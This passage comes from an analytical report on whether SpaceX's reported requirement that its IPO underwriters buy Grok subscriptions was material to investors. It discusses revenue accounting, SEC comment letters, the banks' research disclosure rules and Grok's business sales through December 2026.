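| Assumed purchases per year | Share of SpaceX's revenue | Share of AI segment's revenue | Share of xAI's AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two banks at $10 million each | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |
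| Five banks at $20 million each | 0.5% | 3.1% | 10% |
| Five banks at $50 million each | 1.3% | 7.8% | 25% |

On any of these assumptions, the purchases are tiny relative to SpaceX's total revenue. A bank that paid $20 million would provide about a thousandth of it. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, which for SpaceX would be about $1.9 billion. The US government provides about a fifth, according to Semafor.

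The AI segment's figures are less clear-cut. In the middle case, the purchases stay below the 5% rule of thumb. Even if Grok cost nothing to run, an extra $100 million would reduce the segment's adjusted loss by only 8%. The purchases exceed 5% in the highest case, but that case requires every lead bank to have spent $50 million a year. The Times reported only that some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions.

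The purchases could have mattered much more to Grok's sales to businesses, for which there is no public figure. Most of xAI's AI revenue may come from individual subscribers. If businesses provided a quarter of the $1 billion, or $250 million, purchases of $100 million would equal 40% of that. The Information reported that most large clients were running only small tests, so a few big bank contracts would have stood out.

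That could matter to an investor trying to judge whether companies wanted Grok. SpaceX planned to expand its AI computing capacity as one of the main uses of the IPO money, according to orthogonal.info. If banks were signing large contracts because they preferred Grok to ChatGPT or Claude, other companies might do the same. Contracts that banks signed to win work on the IPO would be much weaker evidence of future demand, and some might not be renewed.

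SpaceX has good arguments that the requirement was not material. Few people would have valued a $1.75 trillion company differently because of $100 million in software sales. The Times had also published the story two months before the IPO, so SpaceX could argue that the requirement was already part of the total mix of information. An investor could answer that an anonymously sourced report that SpaceX had never confirmed was a poor substitute for disclosure. On the known facts, a claim that the purchases were material because of their size would probably fail. A claim based on what they meant for Grok's prospects is more plausible, but it would depend on contract terms that are not public.

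The case that an underwriter's purchase was a material relationship is also rather weak. Investors care about these relationships because a bank with a stake in the outcome may check the company less carefully. A lender has such a stake because it wants its money back, but a bank that is only a customer has already paid and gains little from a successful offering beyond its underwriting fee. A bank that agreed to an unwelcome purchase to please Musk might also have been reluctant to press him on other matters, though the fee gave it much the same motive.

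### Why the purchases barely affected the accounts in the prospectus

The most recent accounts in the prospectus cover the quarter that ended on March 31, and the Times reported on April 3 that some banks had agreed to pay for Grok subscriptions. A company records subscription revenue as it provides the service, even if the customer pays in advance. Contracts that started in April would therefore have added nothing to the revenue figures in the prospectus.

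The Times gave no dates for the agreements, so some contracts could have started in February or March. Earlier purchases, such as Morgan Stanley's tests of Grok, could also be in the figures. But even $100 million a year is only $25 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of the $4.7 billion that SpaceX reported for the first quarter.

Any large boost to reported revenue from the contracts had to come in the quarters after March, and SpaceX published those results after it was listed. During the IPO, the contracts would have been more useful as something executives could mention to investors, but no report describes them doing so.

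### When money from a supplier counts as revenue

The banks sold underwriting to SpaceX and bought Grok subscriptions from it. Money that a company receives from a supplier can in effect be a rebate. For example, a store that gets $1 million back from a food manufacturer has usually just paid less for the food. US accounting rules therefore require the company, by default, to subtract such money from the cost of what it buys.

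An exception applies when the company gives the supplier a distinct product or service in return. The company can then record a sale, but only up to the price it would charge for that product or service separately. Anything above that price still reduces the cost of the supplier's services.

If a bank paid $20 million a year for a Grok package that SpaceX would sell to a similar company for $12 million, SpaceX could record $12 million as revenue. The other $8 million would in substance be a cut in the underwriting fee, so it would increase SpaceX's capital but not appear in its sales or profits.

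Grok Enterprise has no list price and was still new, so SpaceX would have had to estimate the normal price with few other large contracts for comparison. A high estimate would have let SpaceX record more of the money as revenue. PwC would eventually have to review such estimates, but the audit in the prospectus covered only the years up to 2025.

The rule compares the price with what SpaceX charges other customers, not with the value the bank gets from the product. A bank could buy 55,600 Grok Business seats at the list price, assign 5,000 of them to employees and never use the rest. SpaceX could still record the full $20 million because it had charged the normal price per seat. SpaceX's financial statements can therefore be correct and still give investors the wrong idea of how many people want to use Grok.

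More serious accounting problems arise when a company supplies the money for its own sales. In 2005, Time Warner paid $300 million to settle SEC charges that, among other things, its internet division, AOL, had in effect given customers the money to buy its advertising. The banks' record-low fees make a similar scheme at SpaceX unlikely. The more likely accounting error is recording a discount on the banks' services as software sales.

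### What the SEC asked

SEC staff sent SpaceX their first comment letter on the draft on April 24, three weeks after the Times report, so they had time to ask about Grok.

McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026), in *Post-mortem*, counted 56 comments in that letter. The average in a Deloitte sample of 50 recent IPOs was 22, and the highest was 45. Other complicated companies have received about as many or more, including Alibaba, with 86 in 2014, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, with 55 before its 2021 listing. Four rounds of comments were also normal. The SEC released the letters on July 13, a month after the shares began trading, so IPO investors could not read them before buying.

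Three of the topics that McKenna and Usvyatsky describe are relevant to the Grok purchases, at least indirectly:

- **The AI segment.** One question was whether SpaceX should break its figures down further. Separate figures for advertising on X, individual subscriptions and sales to businesses would have made a sudden rise in bank contracts much easier to spot.
- **Usage.** The staff repeatedly asked why SpaceX did not present monthly active users and other measures of performance. Such figures can help investors see whether people use what customers have paid for.
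- **Revenue recognition.** This is the area of accounting that decides how much of a payment from a bank counts as a sale.

The topics they describe do not include the underwriters' role as customers, and no report has surfaced that the SEC staff asked about it. SpaceX also never changed the customer sentence between drafts, which is some further evidence that the staff did not ask, since companies often revise a passage after a staff question. But this is not conclusive, because McKenna and Usvyatsky found that some staff comments led to no change in the text. According to an article in the National Law Review, investors generally cannot be sure which revisions the SEC prompted until the letters are public.

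If the SEC staff did ask, SpaceX could have answered that the amounts were immaterial, and the staff could have accepted that. The SEC does not verify a company's facts when it reviews a prospectus, so accepting the answer would not have confirmed what the banks paid or why.

### Letters from unions, investors and Senator Warren

None of the main letters that outsiders sent about the offering in May and June made the Grok purchases a central complaint. This is most surprising in the letter from the American Federation of Teachers, because the union based its concerns partly on "press accounts of the offering itself", and the Times article was among the best known of these.

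The Communications Workers of America wrote to the SEC on May 15. Its president's letter, *Material Financial Risks and Disclosure Deficiencies in the SpaceX S-1 Registration Statement* (Cummings, 2026), focused on federal broadband subsidies, which affect Starlink rather than the AI business.

Two more letters followed on June 9, three days before trading began. Warren asked the SEC to delay the IPO, warning that retirement accounts could lose money if SpaceX's valuation fell and that savers would have "little recourse for any corporate misconduct".

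The Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026), whose members include large public pension funds, sent the other letter to SpaceX, objecting to the company's two classes of shares. Holders of Class B stock would elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share existed, and Musk would own most of that class. The council cited the June 3 amendment, which contains the sentence about the banks as customers, but its complaint was about voting rights.

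These groups may have left Grok out because they had larger problems to raise. Musk's control of the board was also easier to prove, since SpaceX had described it in detail in its own filing. To complain about the Grok requirement, they would have had to rely on anonymous sources and could not have told the SEC which banks had bought subscriptions or what they had paid.

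## From the June listing to December 2026

None of these letters delayed the offering. SpaceX priced its shares at $135 on June 11, and they began trading the next day. As of early December 2026, nobody has reported that a bank disclosed a Grok contract in its research, that SpaceX named a bank as a Grok customer, or that a bank canceled its subscription after receiving its fee. Any of these could have helped show whether the Times report was accurate.

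### The shares, the bonds and the banks' earnings

The share price swung widely in the first months. The June and July prices below, except the offer price and the first-day close, come from *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* (Tully, 2026). The August price comes from an analysis of the company's filings by The Primer Desk (2026), and the October price comes from Google's stock page.

| Date | Share price | Event |
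|---|---|---|
| June 11 | $135 | Offer price |
| June 12 | $161 | Close on the first day |
| Mid-June | About $211 | Peak, within three days of trading |
| July 6 | $160 | Day before most underwriters published research |
| Mid-July | About $123 | First fall below the offer price |
| August 5 | $108.27 | Day after the first quarterly results |
| About mid-October | $156.76 | Before or around the third-quarter results |

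Tully writes that the shares had lost nearly 60% of their value by mid-July, but a fall from $211 to $123 is about 42%. Patra and Kapadia (2026) report in *SpaceX postQ* that the shares fell in August even though revenue was 14.6% higher than analysts had expected. The shares then recovered, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* that they rose again in October after the third-quarter results.

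The Grok subscriptions were far too small to affect the share price of a company worth more than $1 trillion, so these swings show almost nothing about them. The fall below $135 gave IPO buyers a loss they could sue over, but no lawsuit about the Grok requirement has surfaced.

SpaceX priced its first bonds on June 23, within two weeks of listing, having raised the sale from $20 billion to $25 billion to meet investor demand. The bonds fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay an average of 5.855% a year, according to the company's second-quarter results (SpaceX, 2026). The Primer Desk refers to "the same five representatives" on the bond sale, most likely the five lead banks from the IPO. Companies with good credit typically pay their banks about half a percent of the amount raised, so the fee may have been around $125 million. A bank that had stayed on good terms with Musk in April could have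 been earning money from a second deal by the end of June.

The IPO also helped the banks' second-quarter results. Ni (2026) reports in *Big banks get second-quarter rocket fuel from SpaceX IPO* that investment banking income jumped at Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and JPMorgan. Goldman Sachs's $100 million fee was almost a fifth of what it had earned from all share sales in the first quarter. Any spending on Grok would be much harder to find, because banks report their technology costs as a single large figure.

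SpaceX may have more work for its advisers. In its third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company refers to "the evaluation of a potential combination with Tesla" and says it does not know whether the talks will continue. A merger of that size would need several banks and law firms. Any bank hoping to work on it has a reason to keep paying for Grok even if its staff rarely use the product, so a renewal would not prove that the bank likes it.

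### What the underwriters' analysts wrote

Banks that sell an IPO wait before publishing research on the company, so that the research does not become part of the sales effort. FINRA, the brokerage regulator, requires them to wait at least 10 days, and they usually wait 25. For SpaceX, the wait ended on July 7, when the banks published bullish notes, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026).

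Tully counted 23 banks on the offering. Seventeen of them set a price target, a forecast of the share price, usually 12 to 18 months ahead. The targets ran from $190 at Stifel to $800 at Raymond James, with a median of $225. William Blair recommended the shares without setting a target, and five banks, including Barclays and Santander, gave neither a target nor a rating. None of the underwriters rated the shares neutral or negative.

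The median was 41% above the July 6 close and implied that SpaceX's value would grow from about $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Raymond James's $800 forecast is for 2031, so it is less of an outlier than it looks. The shares would have to rise about 38% a year to get from $160 to $800 in five years, which would put them at around $221 after the first year, almost exactly the median.

The shares fell nearly 7% on the day the notes came out, according to The Daily Upside, and dropped below $135 within days.

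Ritter, the finance professor, told Tully that the analysts seemed to be copying one another. In his view, they took the current price, added a large increase and avoided standing out. "It all looks pretty mechanical," he said. He thinks they did this because SpaceX had no profits to base a valuation on. He argued that a rise of $1 trillion might be plausible for a company that earns $100 billion a year, but much less so for SpaceX.

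Analysts outside the syndicate disagreed more. MoffettNathanson, a research firm, gave the shares a neutral rating, and the lowest published target was about $62, according to the broker XTB. The lowest target from any underwriter, Stifel's $190, was about three times as high. Underwriters have long been more optimistic than other analysts about the companies they bring to market, so this gap can be explained without the Grok subscription requirement.

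If Grok contracts had influenced the research, the banks that bought the most should have been the most bullish. The Daily Upside gives the targets of four of the five lead banks:

| Bank | Price target | Above the July 6 close | Reported use of Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $205 | 28% | None |
| JPMorgan | $225 | 41% | None |
| Bank of America | $235 | 47% | None |
| Morgan Stanley | $300 | 88% | Yes |

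Morgan Stanley, the only confirmed Grok user, had the highest target by a wide margin. Its underwriting fee does not explain the difference, since Goldman Sachs earned the same amount and was much more cautious. But this is only one bank, and its target may have other explanations. Morgan Stanley has been close to Musk for years, and its SpaceX analyst, Adam Jonas, was already well known for his optimism about Tesla. The other three banks may also have bought Grok without anyone reporting it, which would make the comparison meaningless.

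### Whether a bank should disclose that it buys Grok

In 2003, ten large banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges over research from the dot-com boom, when bankers had pushed analysts to praise companies that were paying the bank for other work. The rules that came out of that period are meant to keep research separate from investment banking. Under FINRA Rule 2241, investment bankers may not approve research before publication, analysts may not help pitch for deals, and a bank may not promise favorable coverage or tie an analyst's pay to a particular deal. An SEC rule also requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their own views.

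Rule 2241 then requires a bank to disclose certain conflicts in each report. SpaceX's underwriters had to disclose, for example, that they had managed its offering and received investment banking fees from the company in the past year. They must also say whether they intend to seek more investment banking work from SpaceX in the next three months, which could include advising on a merger with Tesla.

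The specific items on that list mostly concern money that the bank or analyst receives from the company, or shares they own in it. The list does not mention a Grok subscription, for which the bank pays the company. However, the rule ends with a catch-all for any other material conflict of interest that the analyst knows or has reason to know about. Whether a bank had to disclose a Grok contract therefore depends on whether the contract was a material conflict.

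There is a good case that banks did not need to disclose an ordinary Grok contract in their research reports. Large banks buy software from Microsoft, Google and many other companies that their analysts cover, and readers would learn very little if every report listed every purchase. Paying for Grok also does not make a bank benefit from a higher SpaceX share price. The underwriting fee was a much stronger reason for optimism, and the banks already had to disclose it.

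The case for disclosure is stronger if a bank bought Grok to get work on the IPO. Its analysts have to estimate how much businesses will spend on Grok, and the bank's own contract is part of the evidence. If an analyst cites growing demand from financial firms, readers would want to know that the analyst's employer is one of those firms, and even more that it subscribed because the client insisted. The analyst may not know why the bank subscribed, since the rules keep analysts away from deal negotiations. But the analyst would almost certainly have noticed Grok on the bank's computers, and the Times had published the story three months earlier.

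A sensible rule would be to leave out routine purchases and disclose any contract that was large or connected to a mandate. One sentence would be enough, and the only downside for the bank would be some embarrassment.

In August JPMorgan published a note on SpaceX that presented Grok's sales to businesses as an increasingly important source of AI revenue, according to *SpaceX im Fokus* (2026), an article by the German news service IT-Times. No source has identified JPMorgan as a Grok customer. If the bank had bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of Grok, it would have been forecasting sales that included its own purchases. If it had tried Grok and bought little, readers of the note would have wanted to know that too.

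No press account of the research mentions a disclosure about Grok. Tully covers the July notes in detail and discusses the underwriters' fees, but does not mention the subscriptions. This is weak evidence that the banks did not disclose the subscriptions, because the notes are sent to clients and the disclosures are usually in small print at the back, which journalists rarely quote.

### Grok's sales to businesses

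SpaceX's second-quarter results, published on August 4, were the first to cover the period after the Times report. Revenue from the AI segment more than tripled from the first quarter, to $2.56 billion. Nearly all of the increase came from renting out computing power. SpaceX puts the revenue from its new cloud contracts at $1.6 billion, which leaves roughly $960 million for the rest of the segment.

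| AI segment revenue ($ million) | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 343 | 367 |
| New cloud contracts | 0 | About 1,600 |
| Everything else, including Grok and X subscriptions | 475 | About 594 |

The last row grew by about $119 million, or between $70 million and $170 million allowing for rounding. SpaceX attributes part of the segment's growth to Grok and X subscriptions but does not separate the two or distinguish business subscribers from individual ones.

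The bank contracts could have been a noticeable part of that growth. If five banks were each paying $20 million a year, they would have added $25 million a quarter, about a fifth of the increase. At $50 million each, they would have added $62.5 million, or more than half. But the increase is small enough that individual subscribers could account for all of it, so the results don't show whether the banks had large contracts or any at all.

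The results are similarly inconclusive about Musk's request that banks advertise on X. Advertising revenue rose 7% from the first quarter but was 14% lower than a year earlier. Any bank campaigns were too small to reverse the year-over-year decline.

By the autumn, bank subscriptions could no longer have made a visible difference to SpaceX's revenue. Total revenue in the third quarter was up 161% from a year earlier, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue reached $7.6 billion and overtook Starlink's, and credits computing leases, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, and Grok, along with reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Bank subscriptions of $25 million would be 0.3% of that AI revenue.

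Anthropic became a far more valuable customer than any bank. In May, it signed a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to The Primer Desk. That is about $41 million a day, more than a bank with a $20 million contract would pay in a year. A buyer listed only as "Customer B" provided 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) takes this to be Anthropic.

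The timing may help explain why the Grok requirement later attracted so little attention. When the Times published its report in early April, xAI's AI sales were around $1 billion a year, and a few large bank contracts would have increased that figure considerably. A month later, SpaceX could make a much stronger case to investors about its AI revenue without the bank contracts. But either party to an Anthropic contract can end it on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX still has some reason to want steadier subscription income.

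SpaceX has not named a bank as a Grok customer in its results. Its August release lists American Airlines, Southwest and several other companies as Starlink customers or partners, but includes no similar list for Grok. A company with contracts from the world's biggest banks would normally want to advertise them. The banks may have refused permission, the contracts may have been small, or SpaceX may have wanted to avoid reminding people of the Times story.

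There are no reports of a bank renewing or canceling a subscription, and it is early to expect any, since a one-year contract signed in April 2026 would run until April 2027. A bank that no longer wanted Grok could let the contract expire, and outsiders might never hear about it.

There is not much new evidence on whether bank employees use the software either. The most direct evidence is still Bloomberg Law's report in May that financiers rarely used it. Sensor Tower app data cited by Barchart (2026) showed Grok's monthly users down 5% in April and May from the previous quarter, and downloads down 22% from a year earlier. Those figures mostly reflect the general public, and a banker who used Grok through the bank's own systems would probably not appear in them.

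### Grok's standing by the end of the year

In July xAI released Grok 4.5, which SpaceX describes as its largest and smartest model yet, designed for coding, office work and multi-step tasks. xAI trained it alongside Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. A bank that signed up in April had a much better product by the summer if its contract included new models.

The analyst Cory Johnson argued that SpaceX had computing capacity to lease out because Grok had failed to impress, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). His argument is plausible, since a company whose own chatbot was short of computing power would be unlikely to lease so much to a competitor. But the leases were also good business. Before depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring costs, the AI segment went from a loss of $609 million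 in the first quarter to a profit of $1.15 billion in the second.

On November 10, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*). He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. His remark makes it harder to argue that a bank would choose Grok over Claude for its quality, although price or access to posts on X could still be a reason. It does not settle what a bank should have bought in April, when the models were different and Grok was competitive at reading contracts.

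By early December SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build", according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (DevOps.com, 2026). This will complicate any later evidence, because a bank whose programmers were using Cursor before SpaceX bought it could now count as a Grok customer without making a new decision. If SpaceX reports a rise in Grok's business customers in 2027, some of them will have come with Cursor.

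### The Anthropic and OpenAI offerings

Anthropic had filed an amended S-1 by November 2026, and bankers had been expecting OpenAI to go public since the spring. Both companies sell AI to the banks that would want to underwrite them. Morgan Stanley has used OpenAI's models since 2023. By February 2026, Goldman Sachs had spent about six months working with Anthropic's engineers to build tools for tasks such as accounting and vetting new clients. JPMorgan evidently uses Claude too, since in June it had to block its Hong Kong staff from using it.

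No published report describes either company making such a purchase a condition of working on its offering. The known purchases also look different from what the Times described, because many began long before the IPO contests and thousands of companies with no role in an IPO buy the same products.

That popularity would also make pressure harder to detect. Anthropic would gain little by demanding that its underwriters buy Claude if they already spend heavily on it. But a bank hoping to be chosen might hesitate to cancel its contract, or might buy extra seats, without being asked. Musk had to ask because, on the available evidence, few banks were buying much Grok on their own.

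The disclosure problem is at least as large for Anthropic and OpenAI as for SpaceX. Their main business is selling AI, and the banks whose analysts will value them may be much bigger customers of theirs than they ever were of Grok. Those purchases can be relevant to investors even if the banks made them voluntarily. An analyst who predicts rapid growth in banks' spending on Claude should be able to tell readers whether the forecast includes spending by the analyst's own bank.
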